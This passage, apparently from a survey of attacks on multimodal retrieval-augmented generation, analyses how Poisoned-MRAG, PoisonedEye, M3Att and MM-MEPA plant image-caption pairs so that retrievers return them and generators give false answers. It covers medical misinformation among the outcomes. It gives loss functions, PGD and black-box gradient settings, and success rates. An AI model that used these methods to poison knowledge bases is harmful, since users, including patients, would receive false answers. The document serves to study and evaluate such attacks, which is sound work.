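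### Why the caption carries the answer

The image and caption have separate roles because neither version of the attack assumes access to the generator's parameters. Without them, the attacker can't compute a gradient from the wanted answer back to the pixels. Writing the caption doesn't require a gradient, since the surrogate can write a description, test it and rewrite it using only ordinary model responses.

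Words are also better suited to conveying the answer. A picture can show a green roof, but it is hard to think of a picture without writing on it that would show which harbour a lighthouse stands in. Because the caption supplies the answer, PGD can use the whole perturbation budget for retrieval. Only the retrieval loss acts on the pixels, so there is no second gradient to conflict with it and make a step worse for retrieval.

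This arrangement has two drawbacks. First, it requires the generator to receive the caption. If the system passes on only the image, the dirty-label entry gives the generator a second copy of the user's photograph and no false claim.

The second drawback is that the text is only as persuasive as the surrogate can make it. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured this for PoisonedRAG's black-box attack, which has the same write-and-test loop but uses only text. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, the attack succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions queries when GPT-4o-mini also wrote the false passages, and on 84% when the stronger GPT-4.1 wrote them. Many of GPT-4o-mini's passages still failed the test after the maximum number of attempts. Retrieval was nearly perfect in both cases. So when separate parts of the entry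 handle retrieval and generation, the part that produces the answer can limit the attack's success.

### Main results

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on 50 target queries from each of two sets of questions about photographs, InfoSeek and OVEN. The InfoSeek knowledge base holds 481,782 image-text pairs, and the OVEN knowledge base holds 335,135. They planted five poisoned pairs per query, and the retriever returned three pairs for each query. The 250 poisoned pairs for all 50 InfoSeek queries equal about 0.05% of that collection.

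The results on InfoSeek, with end-to-end success averaged over the generators, were as follows.

| Version | Access needed | Retrieval success | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | None of the models | 100% | 98% |
| Clean-label | Retriever's parameters | 97% | 90% |

The version that needs less access did better on both measures. Knowing the retriever gains the attacker a pair whose picture matches its caption, but on these figures the attack succeeds somewhat less often. The difference in end-to-end success is about four queries out of 50. A 90% success rate on 50 queries has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, and averaging over several generators barely narrows it because they all answer the same questions. The ordering of the two versions is therefore plausible but not certain.

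Unlike the retrieval rate defined earlier, the rate here counts places in the results rather than queries. This is clear from one of the defence tests, in which a filter removed duplicates and left one dirty-label pair per query. The retrieval rate was then 33%, or one place in three. A rate of 100% therefore means that poisoned pairs took all three places for every query, so the generator received no clean entries.

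In the clean-label version, poisoned pairs filled 145 or 146 of the 150 places (97%), leaving four or five clean pairs across the whole test. At most one query can therefore have had an entirely clean context. The attack failed on an average of five queries, so most of the failures must have happened with poisoned pairs in the generator's context.

This is a little surprising, because the two versions rely on the same kind of caption. The copied photo may also help with the answer. Finding the user's exact picture in the context is good evidence that the text beside it is about the same building, while a photo of some other lighthouse is weaker evidence. If so, the image influences the answer even in an attack that includes it only for retrieval.

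### Attacks that aim at one condition

Liu and colleagues compared Poisoned-MRAG with attacks designed for other settings, several of which address only one of the two conditions. Visual prompt injection puts written instructions into an image to steer the model that reads it. These images resemble neither the user's photo nor the question, and none were retrieved, so the generator never received the instructions.

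PGD applied to the image alone took only 19% of the places, which is low for a method designed to raise similarity. A likely reason is that it optimizes only the image half of the fused vector. In the lighthouse example, the image terms can add at most 1.56 to the fused score, while the best clean pair scores 1.92, so no image can win if the caption contributes nothing.

These comparisons show that a pair has to satisfy both conditions, which PoisonedRAG had already established for text. They are weaker evidence that Poisoned-MRAG is a particularly good way to satisfy them, because the baselines were not designed for a retriever that fuses images with captions. Zhang and colleagues later ran a harder comparison, described below, that gave a rival attack the same copied photo and changed only the text.

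### How demanding the test was

The experiment favours the attacker in several ways. Poisoned entries filled all three places in the context, so only the generator's own knowledge and the user's photo could contradict the false claim. In Joint-GCG, by comparison, the single planted text shared the context with four clean ones.

If the retriever returns more entries than the attacker planted, some must be clean. With five poisoned pairs among ten retrieved entries, for example, half would be clean. Those clean entries may not be enough to correct the answer. In text-only tests on Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks stayed effective however many texts the retriever returned, because the additional clean texts were mostly irrelevant.

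Clean entries helped much more when they contained the correct answer. When Zhang and colleagues added five texts supporting the correct answer for each target question, the success rate of PoisonedRAG's black-box attack fell from 62% to 11%. With 30 such texts, it fell to 3%. Few real collections would contain texts like these, because each one began with the target question, the same method the attack uses to get its own texts retrieved. The result still indicates that an attack's success can depend heavily on the absence of competing texts with the correct answer.

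Competition from genuine entries was probably weak on InfoSeek too. When Wei and colleagues tested their retriever on the same collections without any attack, it placed a correct pair in the top five for 48.9% of InfoSeek queries and 67.6% of OVEN queries. These figures cover the full test sets, of which the 50 attacked queries are a small sample. But they suggest that genuine entries often score poorly, because a typical one pairs a different photograph with an article that doesn't repeat the question. A planted pair that contains the user's exact photo and words easily outscores them.

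The attack's strongest assumption is that the attacker knows those exact inputs. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that most attacks on multimodal RAG require access to users' future queries. For text, the assumption is often reasonable, since many people phrase a simple question in similar ways. It is harder to defend for photographs, because a tourist who photographs the lighthouse creates a file that nobody else has. An attacker could at best plant another photo of the same building, which would lower the photo–photo term from 1.00 to something like the clean pair's 0.78.

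The assumption holds better where many users submit the same file, such as a shop's product picture or an image spreading on social media. The attack could also work without the exact photo, because the question in the caption can also produce a high score. In the example, with another photo of Port Ellery that matched the clean pair's image terms, the question and false description would score 2.04, still above 1.92.

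If the user asks a question without uploading a photo, there is no picture to copy. The score then reduces to

T(s)·T(c) + T(s)·V(I)

and the second term is small because of the modality gap. The caption now has to do nearly all the work for both conditions, which is essentially PoisonedRAG with a picture attached. The 100% retrieval rate therefore applies to queries that include an image, and says little about systems that take only written questions.

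### Text attacks do as well with the same photo

In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues made the harder comparison, between the dirty-label attack and attacks written for text-only RAG. They ran the dirty-label attack on 50 of the 17,593 InfoSeek queries, with the same knowledge base of 481,782 pairs. They then ran the text-only attacks with the user's photo attached to each planted text. Since every attack used the same picture, the differences between the attacks come from the text.

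The table shows end-to-end success rates for six generators: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The averages are calculated from the six results.

| Attack | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label Poisoned-MRAG | 68% | 96% | 86% |
| PoisonedRAG's black-box text, with the photo | 66% | 85% | 79% |
| Text prompt injection, with the photo | 45% | 99% | 86% |
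| CorruptRAG, first version, with the photo | 70% | 98% | 86% |
| CorruptRAG, second version, with the photo | 83% | 98% | 92% |

CorruptRAG is a text attack designed to maximize the effect of each planted text. Its second version beat the dirty-label attack on average, and two other adapted attacks matched it. PoisonedRAG's text did somewhat worse, but with 50 queries, a 7-point gap between two averages is too small to mean much. More importantly, attacks with no multimodal design of their own became effective once they had the user's photo.

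The dirty-label attack was less reliable here than in the original experiments, where its success rate averaged 98%. It succeeded at least 90% of the time on the four OpenAI models, but only 74% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the attack failed, the answer was usually still wrong. Gemini answered only 4% of the questions correctly, so 28% of its responses were neither correct nor the attacker's target. Some of those would have been wrong without an attack, since InfoSeek questions are hard, but the pattern is consistent with the context containing no genuine evidence.

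Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of the adapted attacks to weak alignment between images and texts in the knowledge base. An entry's picture and caption don't have to match closely, so an attacker can leave the picture unchanged and work only on the caption. In their view, this effectively reduces the task to a text attack.

CLIP-SF's formula supports this explanation. Each of its four terms compares part of the query with part of the entry, and none compares the entry's picture with its caption. The mismatch between a photo of Port Ellery and a text about Saltby therefore doesn't itself lower the entry's score. Under cosine similarity, the mismatch would even raise the score slightly, because cosine similarity divides by the length of the entry's fused vector. The square of that length is 2 + 2V(I)·T(c), which is smaller when the picture and caption disagree.

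Zhang and colleagues didn't test the clean-label version, which pairs the caption with a matching image. The match gives no advantage with a retriever that never checks whether image and caption belong together. Perturbing the image takes extra work and came with a lower success rate, so it would be worthwhile only where a human reviewer or a filter makes that check before the pair enters the knowledge base.

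## PoisonedEye and M3Att aim at questions not known in advance

In Poisoned-MRAG, the attacker has to know which photo the user will upload. Two other attacks on image-text pairs require less. In the class version of PoisonedEye, the attacker only has to know what kind of photo to expect. In M3Att, which targets medical systems, the attacker only needs a sample of images resembling those in the knowledge base. Both attacks keep Poisoned-MRAG's division of work between image and text.

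### One image for many queries

When the attacker knows the query, the planted entry has to outscore the k-th best clean entry once. When the query is unknown, the entry should do so for as many of the likely queries as possible:

maximize Pr[p ∈ Rₖ(q, D ∪ {p})], for q drawn from the queries users may send

As before, attackers replace this goal with one that changes smoothly, here the average similarity. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the vectors of n sample queries and v the vector of the planted entry, all of length 1. Then

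(1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ · v = μ · v, where μ = (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ

So raising the average similarity to n queries is the same as moving towards one point, the centre of the queries. PGD works as usual and only its target changes. But the average can't exceed the length of μ, which depends on how alike the queries are:

‖μ‖² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) c̄

Here c̄ is the average cosine between two different sample queries. More varied queries lower the best average cosine that any single entry can reach with them.

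Suppose the attacker wants to target users who upload photos of any lighthouse, and collects 60 such photos with an average pairwise cosine of 0.70. The length of μ is then about 0.84. An image that points exactly towards the centre would average 0.84 across the photos, while a copy of one user's photo would score 1.00 with that photo and about 0.70 with the rest. A score of 0.84 would beat the genuine Port Ellery picture from the earlier example, which scored 0.78 against the user's photo, but would lose to a clean near-duplicate at 0.90.

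A high average also does not guarantee that the entry passes the threshold for many queries. If half the photos show lighthouses by day and half by night, an image aimed at the midpoint might narrowly miss the threshold for both groups. An image aimed only at the daytime photos could pass it for half the queries, despite a lower average. Planting one image for each group, as M3Att does, would be better still.

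### PoisonedEye moves from one query to a class

*PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a known query and plants one image-text pair, compared with five in Poisoned-MRAG. The pair is built to satisfy one property for retrieval and one for generation, which correspond to the two conditions that PoisonedRAG set for text. The paper then extends the attack to a whole class of queries, such as all photos of one kind of place.

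Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *DSPrompt*, describe the construction in detail, because they re-ran the class version to test a defence. As in CLIP-SF, the pair's vector f(p) is the sum V(I) + T(c), here rescaled to length 1. With f(q) for the query's vector, the attacker uses PGD on the image to minimize

(1 − β) ‖f(q) − f(p)‖² + β ‖V(I) − T(c)‖²

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, so the first term is the usual retrieval loss in another form. The second term moves the image closer to its own caption. *PoisonedEye* includes it in a stronger version of the attack, meant to survive a defence that replaces a retrieved image's caption with better-matching text. Liu, Lai and colleagues set β to 0.4, so the retrieval term has 60% of the weight.

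This loss is a weighted sum of two objectives, both optimized over the same pixels. Neither objective targets the false answer, which the attacker relies on the caption to supply. The loss does not include the generator, so the attacker needs only the retriever's parameters.

For the class version, the attacker replaces f(q) with the centre of the class, estimated from 60 images in the class. PGD runs for 100 steps with a perturbation budget of about 16/255. The caption also has to suit every query in the class, so in the re-run it instructs the generator to answer that it doesn't know, which fits any question.

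The query photos came from Places365, which sorts photos into 365 kinds of scene, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, mostly of objects. The knowledge base held two million image-text pairs from Wikipedia. The main retriever was a version of CLIP, and the system used three retrieved pairs per query. With no defence in place, one planted pair gave these results.

| Query photos | Poisoned pair ranked first | Poisoned pair in the top three | End-to-end success |
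|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 82.3% | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| ImageNet | 71.4% | 88.8% | 62.7% |

When the system retrieved the poisoned pair, it gave the attacker's answer about 92% of the time on Places365 and 71% on ImageNet, assuming it never gave that answer without retrieving the pair. The undefended system was also vulnerable with another retriever, SigLIP, and with both generators tested, LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen-VL.

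These rates are high for one pair among two million, though the attack is probably easier than the size of the collection suggests. The clean pairs are about Wikipedia subjects, and few may closely match an ordinary photo of a kitchen or a car park. The rates also vary with the setup. In another test on Places365, with ten query photos per category, the top-three rate was 77% and the end-to-end success rate was 66%.

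In these tests, the system gave the generator the user's photo and question and the retrieved captions, cut to 300 characters, but not the retrieved images. So once a planted image and caption had been retrieved, only the caption could directly influence the answer. The system also instructed the generator to rely on the retrieved text rather than on its own knowledge, which helps an attacker.

The choice of answer makes success a little harder to interpret, since a system may say it doesn't know even without an attack. On ImageNet, 62.7% of answers matched the attacker's and 39.8% matched the answer the system gave with a clean knowledge base. These add up to 102.5%, so at least 2.5% of answers counted as both.

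Planting more pairs for the same class hardly helped. When Liu, Lai and colleagues raised the number from one to ten on Places365, a poisoned pair still ranked first for 82% of queries, and end-to-end success rose from 81.2% to 82.8%. All ten pairs target the same centre, so they probably reach the same queries and miss the same unusual ones.

*Spa-VLM* (2025) also combines adversarial images with misleading text, and reports success rates above 80% after planting five pairs. Attacks designed for text-only RAG failed every time in its tests, probably because they lacked a suitable image, since such attacks did well in the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues when the user's photo was attached.

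### M3Att spreads its images over the corpus

Yang and colleagues, who presented M3Att at ACL 2026, attack systems that help to interpret medical images. A user submits a chest X-ray or a microscope image of tissue, and the retriever looks for similar images in a collection of image-text pairs. The generator then receives the matching pairs, including the reports or labels that accompany the images. The score compares only the two images:

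score = cos(V(x), V(I))

The text has no effect on this score, so an attacker can rewrite it without making the pair harder to retrieve. With PoisonedEye's fused vectors, any change to the text also changes the pair's vector.

Chest X-rays look much more alike than holiday photos do, so their average cosine c̄ is high and an image at the centre lies close to every query. But thousands of genuine X-rays also lie close to every query, which raises the threshold a planted image has to beat.

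The attacker starts with a reference set, a sample of images from the same distribution as the knowledge base. Yang and colleagues argue that an attacker could collect one by querying the system. The attack then has three steps:

1. Sort the reference images into 40 clusters by their embeddings. For each cluster, average the vectors of the 50 images nearest its centre to get a target μ_c.
2. From a separate pool, choose a few images that already lie close to μ_c. Run ten PGD steps on each and keep the one that comes out best.
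3. Run 500 more steps on that image to raise its cosine similarity to μ_c, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

This gives 40 poisoned images, one per cluster, which make up less than 1% of the knowledge base in every test.

With white-box access to the retriever, PGD uses exact gradients. Without its parameters, M3Att estimates them from similarity scores. Let S(x) be the similarity between image x and its target, and let u₁, …, u_m be random directions, each of which changes all the pixels a little. The estimate is

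∇S(x) ≈ (1/m) Σⱼ [(S(x + σuⱼ) − S(x − σuⱼ)) / 2σ] uⱼ

The fraction measures how fast the similarity rises along one random direction, uⱼ, using a small step σ each way. Multiplying uⱼ by this fraction weights the direction positively if it raises the similarity and negatively if it lowers it. Averaging the results over many random directions approximates the gradient. Yang and colleagues took about 4.4 minutes to make one image this way and about three hours to make all 40.

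This version of the attack needs no parameters, but both it and the clustering need the retriever's embeddings or similarity scores for images the attacker submits. This is hard to reconcile with the stated threat model, which rules out access to the retriever's outputs. The attack would fit a system whose retriever is also available as a public embedding service. It would need a surrogate if the attacker couldn't query the retriever at all.

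### How often M3Att's images are retrieved

With CLIP as the retriever on IU-XRay, a collection of chest X-rays with reports, a poisoned pair ranked first for 32.6% of queries, in the top three for 60.7%, and in the top five for 75.9%. If the retriever picked entries at random from a collection with less than 1% poison, a poisoned pair would appear in the top five for fewer than 5% of queries.

Yang and colleagues report that black-box results were comparable to white-box results across the retrievers they tested. This is plausible because the target is a single point in the embedding space, and the estimated gradients only need to be accurate enough to approach it over 500 steps. PGD also uses only the sign of each gradient value, so errors in a value's size don't change the update.

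Each image appears in the top five for only a small share of queries. In a case study, optimization raised that share for one image from 0.01% to 5%. Yang and colleagues call this a large proportion, which seems generous, but it is about twice the 2.5% of queries that an average cluster out of 40 would contain. If 40 images each appeared for 5% of queries independently, at least one would appear for about 87% of queries. The measured 75.9% may be lower because some images appear for the same queries, or for fewer queries than the one in the case study.

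Coverage therefore comes mainly from the number of images and their spread. As the share of poison in the knowledge base rose to 8%, the top-five rate approached 100%. With the other settings fixed, using more clusters also helped at first, but the gains then levelled off, probably because chest X-rays and tissue images fall into a limited number of types. Increasing the perturbation budget likewise helped at first and then brought little further improvement.

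### Misinformation that looks like a judgement call

An obviously false medical report may fail even if retrieved, because the generator has enough medical knowledge to ignore it. M3Att therefore changes details on which doctors could reasonably disagree. It uses a language model, GPT-5, to rewrite the genuine report so that it misstates how serious a finding is, favours a similar-looking condition, or misrepresents the risk. The rewritten report keeps the original's style and is internally consistent.

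To check how plausible the reports are, Yang and colleagues asked two doctoral students in medicine to find the altered ones among 200. The students' average F1 score, which combines the share of altered reports they found with the share of their choices that were right, was 0.49 when 20 reports were altered and 0.09 when two were. The students had trouble, but they weren't guessing, since marking every report as altered would score only 0.18 and 0.02, respectively. The score was lower with two altered reports partly because they were rarer, so a few false alarms were enough to outweigh any correct choice.

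### Effect on diagnosis and reports, compared with LIAR

M3Att does not target a chosen answer for each question, so Yang and colleagues measure how much the system's performance drops. They compare M3Att with LIAR, the text attack also used as a baseline for Joint-GCG, because most multimodal attacks need to know the query. They adapt LIAR by optimizing a 60-token string to match a cluster centre.

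The table shows results with SigLIP as the retriever and one retrieved pair per query. Scores are averaged over five generators (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5 and the medical model LLaVA-Med) and over the datasets for each task. For questions and classification, scores are rescaled so that 0 means no better than guessing and 100 means every answer is correct.

| Task | No attack | LIAR | M3Att |
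|---|---|---|---|
| True/false questions on chest X-rays | 64.7 | 62.3 | 58.8 |
| Multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays | 61.1 | 58.8 | 56.4 |
| Factual consistency of X-ray reports | 58.7 | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| Completeness of X-ray reports | 52.1 | 49.7 | 47.5 |
| Classification of tissue images | 58.9 | 55.1 | 51.1 |

M3Att lowered scores by an average of 5.8 points across all generators and datasets, while LIAR lowered them by 2.8. Yang and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.78% from M3Att in the overall results. The adjusted scale makes some of these effects look larger than they are. For example, GPT-4o's score on true/false questions about IU-XRay fell from 95.9 to 89.1, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 98.0% to 94.5%.

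The average effect is modest largely because many queries never retrieve a poisoned pair. For the queries that do, Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 61.5 on true/false questions about IU-XRay, compared with 89.6 for the clean system (averaged over retrievers). If a poisoned pair comes first for 32.6% of queries, the overall score should fall by about a third of that gap, to 80.5. With CLIP it fell to 77.9, reasonably close to this estimate.

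The attack affected GPT-5 less. When GPT-5 received a poisoned pair for the same kind of question, it scored 87.4, compared with 93.9 for the clean system and 88.3 without retrieval. The false report cancelled the benefit of retrieval but did little further harm.

LIAR is a weak baseline for this task because it has to bring a text vector close to a cluster of image vectors, across the modality gap. Its optimized vectors also don't correspond exactly to words, so converting them back into tokens moves them away from the target. M3Att's lead may come partly from using an image to match images, but M3Att's text also seems to matter. Among queries that retrieved poison, the average true/false score on IU-XRay was 53 for M3Att and 61 for LIAR, although the set of queries was different for each attack.

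M3Att's ablation confirms that the attack needs both optimized images and false text. Performance recovered for every generator when Yang and colleagues left the images unoptimized, or when they kept the optimized images but restored the genuine reports.

### What wider coverage costs

The results suggest that attacks aimed at more queries have weaker retrieval for each query. The table compares the two attacks with the clean-label version of Poisoned-MRAG, which Liu, Lai and colleagues also re-ran.

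| Attack and queries | What the attacker knows | Planted pairs | Ranked first | In the top three | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned-MRAG, clean-label, InfoSeek | The exact photo and question | 5 per query | 100% | 100% | A chosen false answer |
| PoisonedEye, class version, Places365 | The kind of photo | 1 per class | 82% | 88% | "I don't know" |
| M3Att, IU-XRay with CLIP | A sample of similar images | 40 in total | 33% | 61% | Any plausible error |

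The datasets and numbers of planted pairs differ, so the size of the gaps means little, but the similarity scores differ in the same direction. Optimization for a known query raised the average cosine similarity between the poisoned pair and the query to 0.97. For PoisonedEye's class version, the average was 0.68, just above the 0.67 for the clean pairs used for comparison. A pair near the centre of a class can rank first for most of the class's queries, but by small margins.

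Planting more pairs can make up for this if they cover different queries. Repeating PoisonedEye's strategy ten times at one centre gained almost nothing, while M3Att reached more queries by spreading its images over more clusters. Wider coverage therefore requires planting more entries.

The intended answers also become less specific down the table, but the researchers designed the attacks that way. No ablation changes how specific the false answer is while keeping the queries the same. A refusal may also be easier to produce than a false fact. The clean-label attack succeeded on 60% of queries despite perfect retrieval, while PoisonedEye's class version succeeded on 81% on Places365 with a lower retrieval rate. This is weak evidence because the questions were different.

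A specific falsehood can still work for a large group of queries if they share the same correct answer. A caption that places the Port Ellery lighthouse in Saltby could mislead everyone who uploads a photo of it and asks which harbour it stands in, but not someone who asks how tall it is. The number of different answers the queries require seems to matter more than the number of queries.

M3Att's results are consistent with this. Images in one cluster of tissue samples probably share a label, so a single false label can be wrong for nearly all of them. On the CRC100k tissue collection, GPT-4o's score fell from 93.3 with the clean system to 0 on queries that retrieved a poisoned pair. On true/false questions about chest X-rays, where each question may concern a different detail, its score fell only from 89.6 to 61.5. An altered report can be irrelevant to the user's question or happen to be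 right for that patient. A universal attack like the uncaptioned image from Shereen and colleagues avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a false fact.

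## MM-MEPA changes only the text attached to an image

In MM-MEPA, which appeared in March 2026, the attacker leaves a genuine image unchanged and writes only its metadata, meaning the caption or alternative text stored with it. That text has to get the entry retrieved and also produce the false answer, even though the image may show the correct one. In Poisoned-MRAG, PoisonedEye and M3Att, by contrast, the attacker supplies the image, either by copying a photo or by perturbing its pixels.

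In one example, a user asks what style of earrings the singer P. Susheela is wearing. The planted caption falsely describes them as studs. None of the other captions mentions earrings, so the system repeats the false answer.

The attacker can either add an entry that pairs the genuine image with a false caption or rewrite the caption of an existing entry. Rewriting is stronger because it also removes the genuine caption, but it requires permission to edit other people's entries. The main results seem to come from adding entries, since the genuine evidence and the poisoned captions compete for the same places in the retrieval results.

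### A score that combines picture and caption

The user types a question without uploading a photo, and the retriever compares it with both parts of each entry. For an entry e with image I and metadata m, a hybrid score of this kind is

score(q, e) = w · cos(T(q), T(m)) + (1 − w) · cos(T(q), V(I))

where w is the weight given to metadata. With equal weights, these are the two terms that remain in CLIP-SF's formula when the query has no photo.

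Suppose the attacker adds an entry with the genuine image and a false caption m′. Its lead over the genuine entry is

w · [cos(T(q), T(m′)) − cos(T(q), T(m))]

The image terms cancel, so for any w above zero, the planted entry outranks the genuine one whenever its caption is closer to the question. The weight w still affects how both entries rank against the rest of the knowledge base.

In the Port Ellery example, let the question about the roof score 0.30 against the genuine photo, 0.66 against its genuine caption and 0.78 against a caption that calls the roof green. An entry about another lighthouse scores 0.22 for its photo and 0.70 for its caption, which discusses roof colours. (These numbers are again invented.)

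| Weight on metadata | Planted entry | Genuine entry | Other lighthouse | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 | Planted and genuine, tied |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.27 | Planted, genuine |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.46 | Planted, genuine |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.65 | Planted, other lighthouse |

A heavy weight on metadata helps the attacker in a second way here, by pushing the genuine entry out of the context.

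### Writing the caption under a constraint

MM-MEPA treats the choice of caption as a constrained optimization problem. In simplified form, the attacker looks among captions that state the false answer and tries to

maximize cos(T(q), T(m)) subject to cos(V(I), T(m)) ≥ δ

The first expression is the retrieval goal. The second requires the caption to stay reasonably similar to its own image, so that a filter comparing the two does not reject the entry. The threshold here limits how suspicious the entry looks, whereas in the constrained version of Joint-GCG's problem discussed earlier, it guaranteed retrieval.

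The problem has no generation loss. Instead, GPT-4.1 mini writes several candidate captions from a description of the image, the question and the correct answer. Each caption has to sound factual and support a plausible wrong answer. The attack then solves the problem by scoring each candidate with an embedding model, discarding any below δ and keeping the one closest to the question.

The attacker needs a language model and an embedding model, but no gradients and no access to the generator. An attacker who doesn't know the retriever can compute the similarities with a surrogate, and the attack reportedly remains effective under black-box assumptions. The attacker must know the question in advance, though rewording it hardly reduced the attack's success.

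The constraint probably does little to hinder the attacker. The detection threshold δ is 0.2, and genuine captions average well above that with every retriever tested. A caption written to match a question about a picture will usually match the picture too. In the example, even the bare question scores 0.30 against the photo. Raising δ to about the level of a genuine caption would force the attacker to use more words to describe the picture, but a filter that strict would also reject many genuine entries.

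### How often the false caption wins

The designers tested MM-MEPA with four retrievers and two generators, BLIP-2 and LLaVA. The questions came from MMQA, where the retriever returned one result per question, and WebQA, where it returned two. The last two columns give the reported attack success rate for the whole system.

| Dataset, retriever | Genuine evidence retrieved, before → after | Poisoned caption retrieved | Attack success, BLIP-2 | Attack success, LLaVA |
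|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMQA, CLIP | 96% → 57% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 40.1% |
| MMQA, FLAVA | 69% → 44% | 38.3% | 48.0% | 36.6% |
| MMQA, OpenCLIP | 98% → 56% | 43.5% | 53.0% | 40.1% |
| MMQA, SigLIP | 15% → 1% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 73.3% |
| WebQA, CLIP | 66% → 53% | 89.1% | 64.5% | 52.4% |
| WebQA, FLAVA | 68% → 54% | 89.1% | 63.9% | 51.6% |
| WebQA, OpenCLIP | 78% → 65% | 94.1% | 66.7% | 54.7% |
| WebQA, SigLIP | 15% → 14% | 11.4% | 25.4% | 24.2% |

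The highest success rate, the 91% given in the abstract, comes from the SigLIP retriever on MMQA. Even before the attack, SigLIP found the genuine evidence for only 15% of questions there. With the other three retrievers, success averaged 45% on MMQA and 59% on WebQA.

On MMQA, CLIP returned either the genuine evidence or the poisoned caption for 98% of questions, and it returned the genuine evidence more often. WebQA's second retrieval slot left room for both, so poisoned captions appeared for about nine in ten questions while retrieval of the genuine evidence fell by only 13 points. SigLIP deviates from these patterns in opposite directions on the two datasets, and the modality gap alone doesn't explain why.

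Some of the reported successes can't be due to the planted caption. The caption can influence the answer only if the system retrieves it, yet on MMQA with CLIP and BLIP-2, the success rate is higher than the retrieval rate. The rates are consistent with totals of 230 questions for retrieval and 202 for attack success. If those are the totals, the retriever returned 93 poisoned captions and the generator gave 101 answers counted as successes, so at least eight successes came without the caption. For SigLIP on WebQA, more than half of the successes must have come without it if both rates cover the same questions.

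MM-MEPA is designed to produce plausible wrong answers, and a generator that lacks the right answer will sometimes produce the same ones without an attack. On a yes-or-no question, any wrong answer matches the attacker's. The success rates therefore overstate the attack's effect, and the fall in accuracy is a useful check. With CLIP and LLaVA, the attack lowered accuracy from 60% to 41% on MMQA and from 38% to 8% on WebQA.

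### When the picture contradicts the caption

In Poisoned-MRAG, the image rarely contradicts the false claim, but in MM-MEPA the false claims are often about things the image shows. MM-MEPA's results suggest that the image gave little protection against them.

On WebQA with OpenCLIP, the retrieval rates of the poisoned caption and the genuine evidence add up to 159%, so both must have been retrieved together for at least 59% of questions. LLaVA answered only 6.3% of all questions correctly under the attack, so it was right on at most 11% of the questions where both were retrieved. Without the attack, it answered 39% of all questions correctly.

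However, these generators may not have been using the pictures much even before the attack. At that point, OpenCLIP found the genuine evidence on WebQA about five times as often as SigLIP did, but this raised accuracy by only two points with BLIP-2 and five with LLaVA. A generator that gains so little from the right picture is unlikely to use a picture to reject a false caption.

Both generators are also old, and models differ widely in how they handle such conflicts. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models images paired with contradictory text and warned them that the text might be wrong. The table shows how often four of the models followed the text, counting only answers that matched either the text or the image.

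| Model | Everyday photos | Brand shown on a web page | Mathematical figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 86% | 59% | 84% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 7% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 1% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10% | 1% | 29% |

The web-page test resembles MM-MEPA most closely, because the false text was in the page's HTML and the model could check it against a screenshot. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet almost never followed the false text. A system with one of these generators would probably resist many false captions that mislead LLaVA, at least when the contradiction is obvious. However, cheaper models such as GPT-4o mini followed false text much more often than these stronger models on photos and mathematical figures.

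Deng and colleagues also found that models follow a text more when it is more relevant to the question. Relevance also gets a caption retrieved, so matching the question and persuading the generator may conflict less in a text-only attack than in one that optimizes pixels.

The nature of the question matters too. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, blurred images and replaced words in texts to vary how reliable each source was. They found that a simple sum predicts which source a model follows:

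log-odds of the text's answer = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

Here e_T and e_V measure how strongly the text and the image favour the text's answer over the image's. β_T and β_V are the model's weights for each source, and π₀ is its preference before it receives either source. Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases with at most one degraded source. On new cases with both degraded, the formula accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in a fourth.

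In the Port Ellery example, suppose both weights are 1, there is no prior preference, and the false caption contributes +3. A close-up of the red roof might contribute −4, which leaves "green" with a probability of 27%. A distant photo contributing −1 would leave it at 88%. If the question is which harbour the lighthouse stands in, the photo contributes nothing and the false answer has a probability of 95%.

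For fine details in documents, the model Qwen3.5-4B tended to follow the image when the scan was clean, but a mild blur was enough to make it follow the text instead. An attacker who changes only metadata would therefore do best to target facts that are small in the image, hard to read or missing from it.

### What the stealth test shows

To test whether the poisoned entries look suspicious, the designers compared how similar genuine and poisoned captions are to the image, measured by cosine similarity. The two distributions were nearly identical, so no threshold on this score would separate them well.

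This shows that the check is weak, but it isn't strong evidence that the captions are hard to notice. The attack requires each caption to stay similar to its picture, so the captions pass a check based on the same kind of score largely by design. An embedding also summarizes the whole caption in one vector, so changing "red roof" to "green roof" may hardly change the vector.

A person who looked at the picture with the question in mind could notice the error immediately, which can make MM-MEPA easier to spot than Poisoned-MRAG's dirty-label version. But the models' written reasoning may not expose the conflict between image and text. In tests with wrong captions, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that in most failures the reasoning matched the answer, because the models treated the caption as true.

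### Systems that never show the caption to the generator

Like Poisoned-MRAG, MM-MEPA works only if the generator receives the caption. Liang and colleagues, whose Vis-Poison attack alters only the image, point out that metadata attacks are less applicable to systems that don't pass text fields to the generator.

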